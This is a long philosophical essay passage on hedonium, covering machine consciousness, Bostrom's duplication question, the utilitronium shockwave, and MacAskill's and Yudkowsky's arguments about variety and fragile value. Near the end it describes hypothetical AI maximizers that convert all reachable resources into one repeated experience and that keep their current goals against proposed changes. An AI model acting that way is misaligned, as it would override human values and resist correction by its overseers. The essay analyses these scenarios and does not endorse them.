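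Integrated information theory, which ties experience to the way a physical system's parts act on one another as a whole, is usually illustrated with networks of 3 to 6 on-off units. If a network of five units could feel a little pleasure, a designer could make about 17 billion of them with as many units as a human brain has neurons. Each network might feel so little, though, that a brain would still produce more pleasure in total.

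The same theory implies that silent neurons may contribute to experience so long as their connections work. A designer who removed every idle part to save resources could therefore change the experience, even if the remaining activity stayed the same. Testing whether the experience had changed would be very hard. Albantakis notes that we can validate theories of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report what they feel, and a mind without language can't report anything.

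*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that today's language models are too similar to systems that only a trivial theory could count as conscious, and that consciousness requires continual learning. The learning requirement would rule out some designs, such as a blissful moment stored in a fixed table. A repeating mind might meet it if it learned something in each cycle and then returned to its starting state.

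A conscious process also has to feel pleasant, and what that requires depends on what pleasure is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether AI agents can fare well or badly, distinguishes two theories. On the distinctive feeling theory, all pleasant activities share one particular feeling. On the hedonic tone theory, pleasantness is an aspect of other experiences, much as volume is an aspect of sounds. The paper tentatively concludes that agents built on language models lack the structure that hedonic tone requires.

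If pleasure is a distinct feeling, a designer might be able to isolate it and discard everything else. If it is instead a property of other experiences, as loudness is a property of sounds, it can't exist on its own. Each copy of the pattern would then have to include another experience, such as a pleasant taste or tune, which would use more resources.

Some researchers consider a much lower standard. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) weighs the evidence for machine consciousness from several standpoints, one of which centres on valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. From that standpoint, a system that responds flexibly to attractive and aversive stimuli has a basic form of consciousness, even without complex thought or self-reflection. Hedonium could then be very simple. The model's description also acknowledges the "gaming problem", that engineers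 can design a system to appear to have pleasant and unpleasant experiences when it has none.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which shares its title with another work, tries to measure something like pleasure in language models. It calls this "functional wellbeing", meaning that models behave as though some things are good for them and others bad, and doesn't claim that they are conscious. The researchers showed models pairs of conversations, presented as the models' own, and asked which had made them happier. They also asked them to rate single conversations from 1 to 7. They found a zero point between good and bad experiences, and trained "euphorics", inputs optimised to raise functional wellbeing.

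A measure of pleasure per joule needs a scale with a zero point, but it isn't clear that this scale measures pleasure. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reports that the two kinds of answer had an average correlation of only 0.47 across 42 models, although they agreed better in larger models. He argues that existing tests don't adequately separate pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgements or role-play. For example, a model might pick the conversation that a helpful assistant would be expected to enjoy.

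Williams also reviews a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who identified patterns of activity inside the model for 171 emotions. The main dimension along which these patterns varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. But the model used the same patterns for the emotions of users and fictional characters as for its own, so it may have been representing joy as a novelist does when writing about a joyful character. Filling the universe with whatever scored highest on such measures would be a gamble, because the link between the score and any feeling is unproven.

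### Duplication and unification

Suppose a program feels bliss and someone runs it on two computers at once. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are two experiences or one. He calls the view that there are two Duplication, and the view that there is one experience with two physical bases Unification. The question is about experiences rather than persons, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

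Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain, and a hedonist would have no moral objection to it. Torturing someone would also add no suffering if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere else. Bostrom finds this very implausible. He thinks such moral implications can bear on how many experiences there are because the physical facts are the same either way, so the question gets its content partly from what it implies for ethics and for our knowledge of the world.

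The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did. Under Unification, nobody could cause a new pain or pleasure, because every possible human experience would already exist.

Unification would also undermine measurements as evidence if the universe is large enough to contain every possible observation. In such a universe, if the radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, most people who measure it will see 2.7, and a few will see 3.1 because something has gone wrong. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because such readings are much more common when the temperature really is 2.7. Under Unification, each precise experience exists only once, so seeing 3.1 would be as common as seeing 2.7, and our reading would not be evidence of the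 true temperature.

Bostrom also argues that Unification is counterintuitive. If it were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered one that had already occurred in a distant galaxy. These arguments make a strong case for Duplication, although those from infinity and from evidence depend on the universe being large enough to contain every experience.

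Bostrom is responding to Arnold Zuboff, who in *One Self* (1990) imagines you and a duplicate of you lying unconscious side by side while surgeons exchange your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to have switched places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that this concerns who owns the experiences. There are two brains at every stage and an experience in each, whether we think the brains have swapped places or only swapped their matter. A hedonist who adds up pleasure needs only the number of experiences.

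### How one computer becomes two

Bostrom next asks when a second experience begins. In his thought experiment, a computer is running a conscious program when someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component. Before this, if something blocked one half of a wire, the current could flow through the other half. Afterwards, each half of the machine is a separate computer that could respond to its own inputs. Bostrom argues that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, and that moving the two halves apart makes no further difference.

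If he is right, hedonium needs independent circuits, which limits how much hardware its minds can share. Two identical minds that shared every component would be one mind. Even doubling each component adds nothing if the paired outputs merge before the next step, because neither set can then run the program independently.

Bostrom's example also suggests a way to save energy. In his idealised computer, the strength of the current doesn't affect the computation, so slicing the machine in two produces a second blissful mind from the same power supply. A designer would keep slicing until the circuits were barely thick enough to work.

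Very thin circuits would presumably make more mistakes, and Bostrom suggests that a machine with unreliable parts might produce only a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. Suppose that each logic gate follows its rule only 99% of the time, but that on one lucky run every gate does what the program requires. If the gates became less and less reliable, the machine would eventually produce random output that matched the program only by chance. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience would vanish at one exact level of reliability. Nor would it grow dimmer, since its content is the same throughout, but there could be less of it.

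This could make unreliable hardware attractive if it uses less energy. If a successful run produced 0.85 of a blissful mind with half the usual energy, it would yield 1.7 times as much pleasure per joule as a fully reliable machine. But the designer would also have to count the energy used in failed runs, and nearly all runs of a long program would fail.

### Tiling if identical experiences are one

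Under Unification, a universe full of identical computers running the same pattern would do no more good than one. If value adds up, the 500 copies of pattern A, each with a value of 10, have a total value of 5,000 under Duplication. Under Unification they produce only one experience, so their total value is 10.

William MacAskill of Forethought points out that even changing the shade of one background object makes a different experience, which counts in full under Unification. Five hundred versions of A with slightly different backgrounds would therefore have a total value of 5,000 again. If the variation made each mind use 1% more resources, there would be room for 495 of them, with a total value of 4,950.

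Making every mind unique wouldn't take much detail. Three hundred background details with two possible forms each give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the mind has to be able to experience those details. Under Unification, a mind capable of only a thousand different blissful experiences could count at most a thousand times, and one that felt only constant bliss could count just once. Unification therefore reduces the value of the simplest kind of hedonium the most.

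The variations add value only if nobody has already had those experiences. In Bostrom's infinite universe, chance would presumably have produced every version somewhere, so building even the first copy of hedonium would add nothing.

The blogger Scott Alexander used Unification in a short story, "Answer to Job" (2015), which appears in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…* Job asks why God didn't make a perfectly just and happy universe. God replies that he did, but that a second identical one would have added nobody, because two people completely saturated by bliss are the same person. Job suggests changing a detail, such as making the sun a cube, but God has already made every such variation. When he ran out of perfect universes, he made ones with some evil, and then ones with a great deal of it, including Job's, as long as they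 held more happiness than suffering.

God can create everything worth creating, so adding a new Job who is only slightly happy takes nothing away from anyone else. MacAskill notes that people with limited resources have to choose between a novel life and a happier one. Under Unification, they would keep making trivial variations of the most efficient pattern for as long as they could, and would never create a life like Job's.

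MacAskill considered basing his own theory, the Saturation View, on Unification, but Unification still allows a future filled with near-copies, which was too close to the uniformity he wanted to avoid. On the Saturation View, near-copies add less and less value even though they are separate experiences.

One can also accept Duplication but deny that two identical experiences are worth twice as much as one. A contributor to the online discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raised this possibility while comparing two gambles. In both, each copy of you has a 1% chance of surviving. In the first, at least one copy is certain to survive, while in the second there is a 1% chance that any will. People who prefer the first gamble may think that identical copies share one experience, or that a second copy matters less once the first is safe.

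Bostrom's arguments address how many experiences exist, but a total utilitarian must also assume that each one has the same value. His example of the brain in pain gives this some support, because torturing a second, identical victim seems just as bad as torturing the first. It is less obvious that the billionth identical moment of bliss is as good as the first.

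## The case for filling the universe with bliss, and whether wanting variety is a mistake

Classical utilitarians give the billionth identical moment of bliss as much weight as the first, so they have a short argument for turning the universe into hedonium. Many people dislike this conclusion. Supporters reply that these critics misjudge how good the bliss would feel, or value variety only because it usually brings pleasure.

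### The argument for a shockwave

The argument combines hedonism and total utilitarianism with the claim that we ought to bring about the best outcome we can. Almost all the matter within reach is rock, gas and plasma that presumably feels nothing. Turning it into hedonium would add an enormous amount of pleasure and take hardly any away, so the premises imply that we should do it if we can.

The proposed method, a hedonium shockwave, uses the self-copying probes that Pearce describes. If every probe makes two others, the fortieth generation has about a trillion probes, several for each star in the Milky Way. The probes would travel at close to the speed of light because the expansion of the universe would put more galaxies out of reach of a slower wave.

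Nobody could launch a utilitronium shockwave for centuries at least, but Pearce, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, argues that utilitarians can't discount future bliss just because it is distant. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a pleasure felt a thousand years from now would count for about 1/21,000 as much as the same pleasure today. With no discount it counts in full, so for a utilitarian, people alive now have a duty to work towards the shockwave.

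Some supporters conclude that the shockwave matters more than almost any other cause. If it would produce 10¹⁵ times as much happiness as everything else humanity might do, raising its probability by one in a billion would be worth a million times as much as everything else.

This multiplication also magnifies mistakes. If hedonism is false, or if the probes fill space with something that feels nothing, the resources of the reachable universe are gone for good. The argument also gives its supporters little distinctive work. Humanity would first have to survive, become much better at spaceflight and find out what pleasure is, and people who merely want our descendants to have time to decide what to do with the universe would work on much the same things.

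The proposal isn't popular, even among people used to strange ideas. LessWrong's *Hedonism* page lists "A practical guide to tiling the universe with hedonium", from December 2024, with a score of −8, and "Illusionists should try to build hedonium", from June 2026, with −1. These scores are only weak evidence of what readers think of the proposal, because readers also vote on how well a post is argued.

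### Pearce's gradients of bliss

Pearce did more than anyone to publicise the utilitronium shockwave, and parts of his essay read like an endorsement. He asks whether it would be so outrageous to see the history of life on Earth as a series of stepping stones to "cosmic nirvana". But he works for a future in which thinking minds have moods that range from good to sublime, which he calls "gradients of intelligent bliss".

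In such a future, differences in mood would still carry information. If human moods now range from −50 to 50, those of the descendants Pearce envisions might range from 70 to 100. A mistake that lowered someone's mood from 95 to 80 would still prompt them to act differently next time, although at 80 they would feel better than anyone alive today. A mind fixed at 100 would get no such signal. Pearce thinks uniform reward is incompatible with intelligence and critical insight, which is why he distinguishes gradients of bliss from stimulating the brain's pleasure centres with a wire.

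He also argues that constant ecstasy wouldn't last. Orgasmic bliss isn't about anything, so it doesn't help a being deal with the world, and selection would presumably work against beings who felt it all day. Minds with gradients of bliss could look after themselves and the universe around them indefinitely, so for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians should aim for gradients.

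This is a good reason for the people running a civilisation not to turn themselves into hedonium. It is a weaker reason not to convert everything else, because unfeeling machines could do the maintenance. Pearce himself says in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), an interview with William Joy, that digital computers can never have unified minds that feel pleasure or pain, and that a superintelligent "zombie" could optimise the world for hedonium without understanding what it was doing.

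Pearce's deeper reason is that, as a negative utilitarian, he sees no duty to add bliss once suffering is gone. In the interview, he calls his view lexical, meaning he would use happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. He still wants a sublime future, because boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life isn't better all count as suffering, and superhuman happiness would get rid of them.

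Pearce also suggests that utilitronium "leaves almost everyone cold" partly because people expect to lose themselves. If someone turned your matter into undifferentiated bliss, the bliss intuitively wouldn't be you, whereas raising your usual mood would leave most of your memories and values in place. But Pearce doubts this fear should carry much weight. People rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during one, and he asks whether anyone would want a far more intense ecstasy to stop.

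Probably nobody would want variety while feeling an overwhelming pleasure, but someone in that state is poorly placed to compare it with anything else. In the 2025 interview, Pearce mentions famished rats that won't cross an electrified grid to reach food but will cross it to stimulate their own dopamine systems. Their behaviour shows how strongly an animal can be driven to repeat an experience, but not that a life spent repeating it is the best one available.

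### What the bliss would be like

Some of the distaste for hedonium comes from associating it with images like a drug addict or a rat pressing a lever. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who isn't a hedonist, thinks these images are misleading. In *Against Meta-Ethical Hedonism* (2022), he writes that if you could feel the best possible pleasure, it would appear to you as "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love", and as something far beyond that. He considers casual scorn for such pleasure foolish.

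Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) reports a similar defence of wireheading, producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain. On this defence, drugs and pornography are poor approximations of wireheading that make it look tawdry. In the review's example, you walk through the woods at sunrise feeling the joy you felt at the birth of your first child, Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity, and the ecstasy of St Teresa. In the afternoon you walk somewhere else and feel a different combination of blisses.

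The example makes wireheading attractive partly by including a wood, a walker and a change of pleasures after lunch. Hedonium might have none of these. Its pleasure might not be especially intense either, because the pattern with the most pleasure per joule could be a mild one, as in Trammell's universe of mediocre experiences. Carlsmith describes the best possible pleasure, but a maximizer would choose it only if producing that intensity took little enough energy.

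A supporter can answer that we are bad at imagining what hedonium would feel like. The Qualia Computing blog's *Hedonium* (2017) holds that our brains are very good at hiding from us what peak experiences are like, so language can only point towards them. If so, disgust at hedonium is poor evidence against it, and enthusiasm is poor evidence for it, since the enthusiasts haven't felt it either.

### Whether we can be surer of pleasure than of other values

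Some hedonists argue that pleasure is the only thing we have good reason to consider valuable. You can doubt whether knowledge or freedom is good in itself, they say, but when you feel pleasure you experience its goodness directly, just as you experience the redness of a tomato when you see it. They claim that we experience no other value this way. If that were right, a preference for a varied universe would be only a hunch, weighed against something we know.

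Carlsmith calls the argument meta-ethical hedonism and rejects it. He likes pleasure a lot and grants, for the sake of argument, that we are directly aware of how it feels, but his objection depends on what goodness is.

Suppose that goodness is a property beyond anything in the natural world, and that pleasure happens to have it. Feeling pleasure acquaints you with pleasure, but not with its goodness. On the usual version of this view, goodness has no effect on anything, including brains. So if eating bricks had this property instead of pleasure, you would have the same beliefs you have now, including the belief that pleasure is good.

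If goodness is some part of the natural world, finding out which part requires working out what the concept of goodness refers to and then checking what in the world fits. We can't do either just by knowing exactly how pleasure feels.

Carlsmith describes a case in which something other than pleasure seems to matter. Phoebe, a physicist who loves her family and her work, has stated in writing that nobody may ever connect her to an experience machine, a device that would give her a pleasant simulated life. Her neighbour Allan has become convinced that only pleasure and pain matter. He drugs her, puts her in a machine and replaces her with an android that has no consciousness. Phoebe feels more pleasure than she otherwise would have, and her family never notices the change. To Carlsmith, this looks like a terrible violation of her will, regardless of its effect on total pleasure.

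A hedonist may explain that reaction away, for instance by arguing that a habit of kidnapping people for their own good would cause a lot of misery. But they have to give such an argument, and can't just say that intuitions about pleasure come from a better source. Carlsmith names Pearce as a prominent defender of something like meta-ethical hedonism, and in 2025 Pearce still held that pleasure and pain disclose "the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value".

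None of this refutes hedonism, and Carlsmith says there are plenty of interesting arguments for it.

### The argument that we mistake variety for pleasure

One of these arguments is that people who reject hedonium have misunderstood their own wishes. It compares them to a man who has only ever seen $1 bills and has learned that a bigger pile of money is worth more. Offered a large pile of ones or a small pile of hundreds, he takes the large pile. He wants the most money but chooses wrongly because he has confused the size of a pile with its value. Supporters of hedonium call this value conflation and think people make the same error about variety.

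The supporters' main example compares two ten-second trips. In one, you spend five seconds at a beach and then five at a waterfall. In the other, you spend all ten at the beach. Every moment has the same valence, meaning how much you would want to live that moment again compared with others. Most people are inclined to prefer the trip with two stops. According to the supporters, this is because they imagine a small thrill when the scene changes. But a thrill would raise the valence of the second half, which in the example is no higher than the first. You can imagine the case properly by supposing either that the waterfall is slightly duller than the beach and the change of scene makes up the difference, or that you forget everything each second and so can't notice the change. The two trips should then seem equally good.

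A second example compares an ordinary, fairly happy middle-class American life with an equally long life spent in a chair, facing a blank wall, at the highest possible valence throughout. The second life sounds dreadful because in real life people who stare at walls are bored or ill, but the person in the example is neither. Supporters say the life at the wall has fulfilment itself, though it lacks the usual signs of fulfilment that the ordinary life has.

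The argument then extends to species. If our descendants gradually evolved into a new species over a million years, we would still care how happy they were, so we evidently don't care only about human happiness. The last step replaces the person at the wall with a small conscious device that feels the same bliss, one of an enormous number filling the universe.

Much of this is convincing as a diagnosis. It's very hard to picture endless repetition without also picturing someone getting tired of it, but a stripped-down mind with no memory of the previous moment couldn't get tired of anything.

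The beach example doesn't prove as much as it seems to, however. It gives every moment the same value and then invites us to conclude that the two trips are equally good. That follows only if the value of a trip is the sum of the values of its moments, and someone who cares about variety for its own sake denies exactly that. A person can like apples and pears equally and still prefer a bowl with one of each to a bowl with two apples. (Some supporters try to derive the summing assumption from more basic premises.)

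The wall example depends on what "valence" means. If it means how pleasant an experience is, we can still ask whether a life of maximal valence is the best life. If it means how much someone would prefer the experience all things considered, nobody could rank the experience with maximal valence below another, but we no longer know that it is a simple one in front of a wall. The argument relies on the first meaning to describe the experience as simple and on the second to conclude that it is the best.

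*Contra hard moral anti-realism* argues more generally that our values begin as rules of thumb that reliably improve experience over the long run, and that we then start treating them as goals. On this view, if you value something other than experience, you are probably valuing a means to better experience. This may well be how people came to like variety, since animals that explored found more food. But we can't judge whether to keep a value by where it came from. Pleasure presumably evolved because it led animals to eat and mate, and hedonists don't conclude that they should care about reproduction instead.

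### MacAskill's case for variety

MacAskill tries to show that variety matters apart from the pleasure it brings. He compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone's life is very good, and hardly any two people are alike. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Homogeneity contains more welfare, but he thinks Variety is better.

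MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love, insight or spiritual communion so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happiness to have it. Suppose this moment scores 99.9 on a scale where the best possible moment scores 100, and both take the same resources to produce. A maximizer would produce the 100-point moment over and over, and nobody would ever experience the other. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss. He adds that Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz had similar thoughts, since all three suggested that a good God would want to create many kinds of worthwhile life instead of only the best kind.

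We can test the intuition that variety matters by applying it to suffering. If the universe contained endless repetitions of one torture, few people would feel relieved that a second, equally painful torture had never happened. MacAskill compares two similar cases. In Diverse Hell, everyone suffers their own distinctive torture, some a little less badly than others. In Uniform Hell, everyone is a copy of whoever suffers most in Diverse Hell. MacAskill is somewhat inclined to call Diverse Hell worse, even though it contains less suffering, but he finds this intuition less clear than the one about good lives. Traditional hells, such as Dante's, tend to be varied, but partly so that the punishments fit the sins. Repetition can also make a punishment worse, since part of the horror of Sisyphus's is that he rolls the same boulder up the same hill for ever.

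If variety mattered only because people enjoy it, we would expect this weaker reaction, because nobody has learned to associate a variety of tortures with enjoyment. MacAskill could reply that goods and bads need not follow the same principles.

MacAskill next imagines a single, extraordinarily long life. You could fill it with a wide range of wonderful experiences, or you could repeat the single best one, with a guarantee that you would never feel bored. He thinks most people would choose the range. He then appeals to an idea that some utilitarians have used to explain impartiality, that the better of two outcomes is the one you would choose if you had to live through every life in it. On this view, if you would want variety in one very long life, you should also want it across the lives in a universe. In his replies to critics for Forethought, he suggests that, morally, perhaps "we are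 all living one life".

One reader of the Forethought replies imagined choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either before, and would take the more amazing one. They compared this to a film, which would be as enjoyable the twentieth time as the first if you could forget the earlier nineteen. On this view, repetition is bad only when it is remembered, and copies of hedonium don't remember one another.

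That describes a single choice by someone who doesn't know what the rest of their life contains. MacAskill is asking about the whole life, seen from outside. A person who cared about their life as a whole would want to know whether they were about to have the amazing experience for the second time or the billionth, and forgetting would only prevent them from knowing. Still, the reader has shown that the preference for variety gets weaker when we consider a single moment from the inside.

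Some pleasures don't seem to fade with repetition. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom suggests that a few decades of study might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare, but that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be no less valuable than one you drank a century earlier. But that tea is part of a life with other things in it, and it's less clear that anyone would want two hundred years of nothing but tea.

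Even if we want variety within a life, we may not want it across lives. Another reader of the Forethought replies pointed out that we judge a life as a whole and don't just try to fit as many good things into it as possible. A purely altruistic god choosing between worlds might have no reason to judge worlds that way. Someone who has the same experience for a million years misses out on others, but in a universe with a million copies of a mind, no copy lives through the repetition.

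MacAskill's third argument is an analogy with art and exploration. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica of it, and each further replica adds less. Reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. If bringing something into existence for the first time has special value, the first instance of a kind of experience may have it too. MacAskill adds that someone who thinks only welfare matters could explain the value of the *David* this way, because the statue made a new type of experience possible.

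This is the weakest of the three. We may admire the original *David* for Michelangelo's achievement in conceiving and carving it, rather than for its novelty. Someone making a replica only has to copy it. Replicas also disappoint people because they have already seen the original or know that it exists. Someone who had never heard of the *David* might be as moved by a perfect copy as a visitor to Florence is by the original, and every copy of a blissful mind experiences its bliss for the first time. Novelty on its own often seems worthless. It's hard to see what the world gains when a polar bear takes a path across the ice that no bear has taken before, if it enjoys that path exactly as much as the usual one.

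### Whether usefulness or uncertainty explains the intuition

MacAskill discusses two ways to explain the preference for variety without treating variety as valuable in itself. Perhaps variety is useful only as a means to happiness, because diverse societies explore and learn more and so end up happier. Or perhaps it's a hedge, because we don't know which lives are best and a diverse future is more likely to contain at least some of whatever turns out to be valuable. He accepts that both benefits are real but still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for them.

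The explanation from usefulness is the stronger of the two. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that people in a uniform world would either have to be deceived about nearly everything in their lives or know that everyone they met was just like them. If they knew, they would probably be less happy than people in a diverse world, because their surroundings would be duller and they would have no interesting company. MacAskill stipulates in his example that they are happier, but we may intuitively judge the world we would actually expect instead.

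Hedging explains less of the preference for variety than it first appears to. Suppose three theories of what makes a life good are equally likely, and each gives value to a different pattern and none to the others. Using all resources for one pattern gives a one-in-three chance of getting all the possible value, while dividing them equally guarantees a third of it. The expected value is the same, so only someone who dislikes risk would prefer to divide the resources. Hedging also can't be a reason to prefer Variety in MacAskill's example, where we are told exactly how good everyone's life is, although people used to uncertainty may still hedge out of habit.

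MacAskill's evidence that any preference for variety remains is mostly his own reaction and his belief that many people share it. He doesn't cite a survey on the choice between one repeated moment and a varied life. He is commissioning research into people's intuitions, but about whether it is repugnant to prefer a huge population whose joys barely outweigh their sufferings. In his replies, he accepts that some people simply think Homogeneity is the best possible future, and says that his theory probably won't do much to persuade them.

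### Whether variety can be good if it is good for no one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety in MacAskill's preferred world. To get from Homogeneity to Variety, you have to make some people's lives worse without making anyone else's better.

*The reified referent* (2026), an essay on the EA Forum, develops this objection with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. The experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other. The essay argues that the world with the massage could be better only from the point of view of an imaginary spectator who looks into both rooms and likes variety. Novelty that somebody feels does have value, but it is already part of that person's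 welfare, so counting it again would be a mistake.

MacAskill answers in the Forethought replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what anyone gains. If we rule out such claims from the start, we must also deny that art, knowledge or the natural environment has any value apart from its effect on welfare. The essay accepts this consequence and treats truth and biodiversity as valuable only for their effects on beings who feel.

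Utilitarians who add up welfare also have a spectator problem, because no one experiences the total. *The reified referent* raises this difficulty and calls it puzzling. It tentatively answers that the total counts only what is present in people's experiences, whereas nobody feels variety, which is a relation between experiences. A commenter replied that choosing to add welfare up, rather than average it or give priority to the worst off, is also a judgement about a world's overall pattern, which nobody in it experiences.

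I think the commenter's point holds as far as it goes: feelings are real, but the instruction to sum them isn't a feeling.

The essay's position also implies that inequality doesn't matter in itself if nobody feels it, which many people won't accept. Suppose two people in sealed rooms, neither aware of the other, could have welfare levels of either 2 and 10 or 6 each. Neither would feel the inequality, and the essay asks why we should prefer the equal world. Anyone who does prefer it already thinks that a pattern can matter even if nobody feels it.

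Thornley also said that no one cares about the extra variety, at least in some sense of "care". The same commenter on *The reified referent* would volunteer for a worse life so that the universe contained something different, even if nobody else benefited. That doesn't prove that variety is valuable, but it is a preference about the world that doesn't depend on anyone benefiting.

So the case for variety rests on an intuition that some people keep after they have set aside boredom, usefulness and risk, and that others never had. The hedonist's claim that only pleasure matters also depends on intuition, and Carlsmith's argument removes one reason for thinking it is better supported. How much this affects the best future depends on how much pleasure would be lost by including variety. Even someone who gave variety very little weight might include both patterns if the second-best were nearly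 as efficient as the best. If it were far less efficient, including it would mean losing most of the pleasure that its share of the resources could have produced.

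## Hedonium as an example of how fragile value may be

People who value variety have another reason to worry about hedonium, because a powerful AI might make something like it by mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that leaving a single item out of an AI's goals could ruin the future, and gives the example of a future in which one experience repeats forever. His example supports a broader claim, called value fragility, that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth little by the right ones.

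### Yudkowsky's argument from boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky writes that a future not shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail will contain "almost nothing of worth". He counts the standards people use to revise their morality as part of it, so he isn't asking anyone to freeze present opinions. He would also welcome a strange future, with a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. But he thinks most goals would lead to something duller, closer to a universe of paperclips.

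Suppose an AI has almost every human value but doesn't mind repetition. Yudkowsky expects it to find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. That experience might be much richer than the stripped-down bliss of Bostrom's hedonist AI, and might include love, insight and humor, but the universe would still consist of one repeated pattern.

Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that values the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. Another might value discovery but not experience, and do real science with nobody there to enjoy it, although he isn't sure this is possible. Hedonium can't have this last fault, since by definition it feels good, but the simplest kinds would have the other two.

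Yudkowsky doesn't set out his argument in steps, and he says it relies on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. The part about boredom runs roughly as follows:

1. By human standards, how good a future is depends on several things, including pleasure, consciousness, contact with reality and novelty.
2. For some of these, a future without that one thing would be worth almost nothing, however much it had of the others.
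3. A maximizer spends nothing on a thing its goal omits, except as a means to something else.
4. Novelty is useful to a maximizer only until it has found the best option, or near enough.
5. After that, a maximizer whose goal omits novelty gets the highest score by repeating the best experience.
6. So an AI with every human value except a dislike of repetition would produce a future worth almost nothing.

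Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) explains which kinds of repetition he objects to. People breathe and change their beliefs when the evidence changes all their lives, and nobody wants to get bored with either. But most people would hate to play the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky concludes that we should seek novelty at a level between the low-level processes that every activity needs and general abilities, such as thinking, that cover an immense range of activities. To a first approximation, something is novel if it can teach you an insight you don't already have.

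By this standard, changing a background detail in each blissful mind achieves nothing, even if it makes every experience technically unique. MacAskill's Saturation View has a similar consequence. But Yudkowsky defines novelty by what a particular mind has already learned. He therefore also needs the disputed claim that variety matters across minds to object to a universe of separate minds that each have one wonderful experience once.

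### Whether any capable AI would get bored

Some critics reply that boredom isn't just a human quirk. They argue that an agent that keeps doing the same thing will never invent a spaceship, so any AI able to take over a galaxy must have some tendency to try new things. One critic pointed out that fruit flies and the coast guard both search by mixing many short moves with a few long ones, because it's an efficient way to find things.

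Yudkowsky agrees that a capable agent has to explore. He thinks boredom evolved to make people explore, and that people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception. A maximizer doesn't need boredom, because it can estimate what a new experiment is likely to gain and stop when the gain no longer justifies the resources.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. It describes an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and can't work out the recipe in advance. If it had a billion galaxies, the AI might use up one of them over a million years, trying every plausible cheesecake and never the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it had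 found and eat nothing else. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

How long the search lasts depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. Suppose each trial uses one unit of resources, and the nth trial raises the value of every remaining unit by a fraction 1/n² on average. With N units, a maximizer should stop after about √N trials. If it has a million units, it runs a thousand trials, which use 0.1% of its resources. If it has a trillion, it runs a million trials, which use 0.0001%. If the improvements shrank as slowly as 1/n, it would use half its resources on the search, but that would require designs to keep improving indefinitely, which is presumably physically impossible.

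Competition is a more serious difficulty for Yudkowsky, because a civilisation whose rivals keep changing the problem can't finish its research and stop. But the minds that do the research needn't be the ones that have the pleasure. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game for ever, while nonsentient AIs look for a better game. A civilisation could likewise use inventive machines to guard hedonium that never changed.

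An AI judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. This counts against the view, held by others, that a superintelligence would notice that a goal without novelty is a mistake and correct it. The same supplement gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes and considers changing its goal to happiness. It correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but it keeps its current goal because it also predicts that the change would lead to fewer cubes.

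### Whether losing one component ruins everything

The second premise is harder to defend. Someone can think that endless repetition makes a future worse without thinking that it makes a future of wonderful experiences almost worthless. Whether omitting one component of value does that much damage depends on how the components combine.

Suppose a good future has five components, and an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among them. If the value of the future is the product of the five amounts, the best plan gives each component 20 units, for a value of 3.2 million. An AI that leaves one component out gives 25 units to each of the others, and the value is zero. But if value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, the best plan has a value of about 22.4, and leaving one component out reduces it to 20, a loss of about a tenth.

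Yudkowsky must have something closer to the product in mind, at least for some components. Consciousness is a good candidate, since many people, including hedonists, think a universe with nobody in it has no value. Boredom is a much less obvious candidate. Someone can agree with MacAskill that Variety is better than Homogeneity and still think Homogeneity, where everyone has an excellent life, is a very good world. MacAskill thinks that caring about variety narrows the target for a near-best future, but that doesn't make every future outside the target worthless.

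The argument also assumes that later replays of a wonderful moment add less value than the first. If the billionth replay added just as much, Yudkowsky's repetitive future would be enormously good. In his example, the person judging the result doesn't add up the value of each replay as the AI does.

### Pleasure without happy lives

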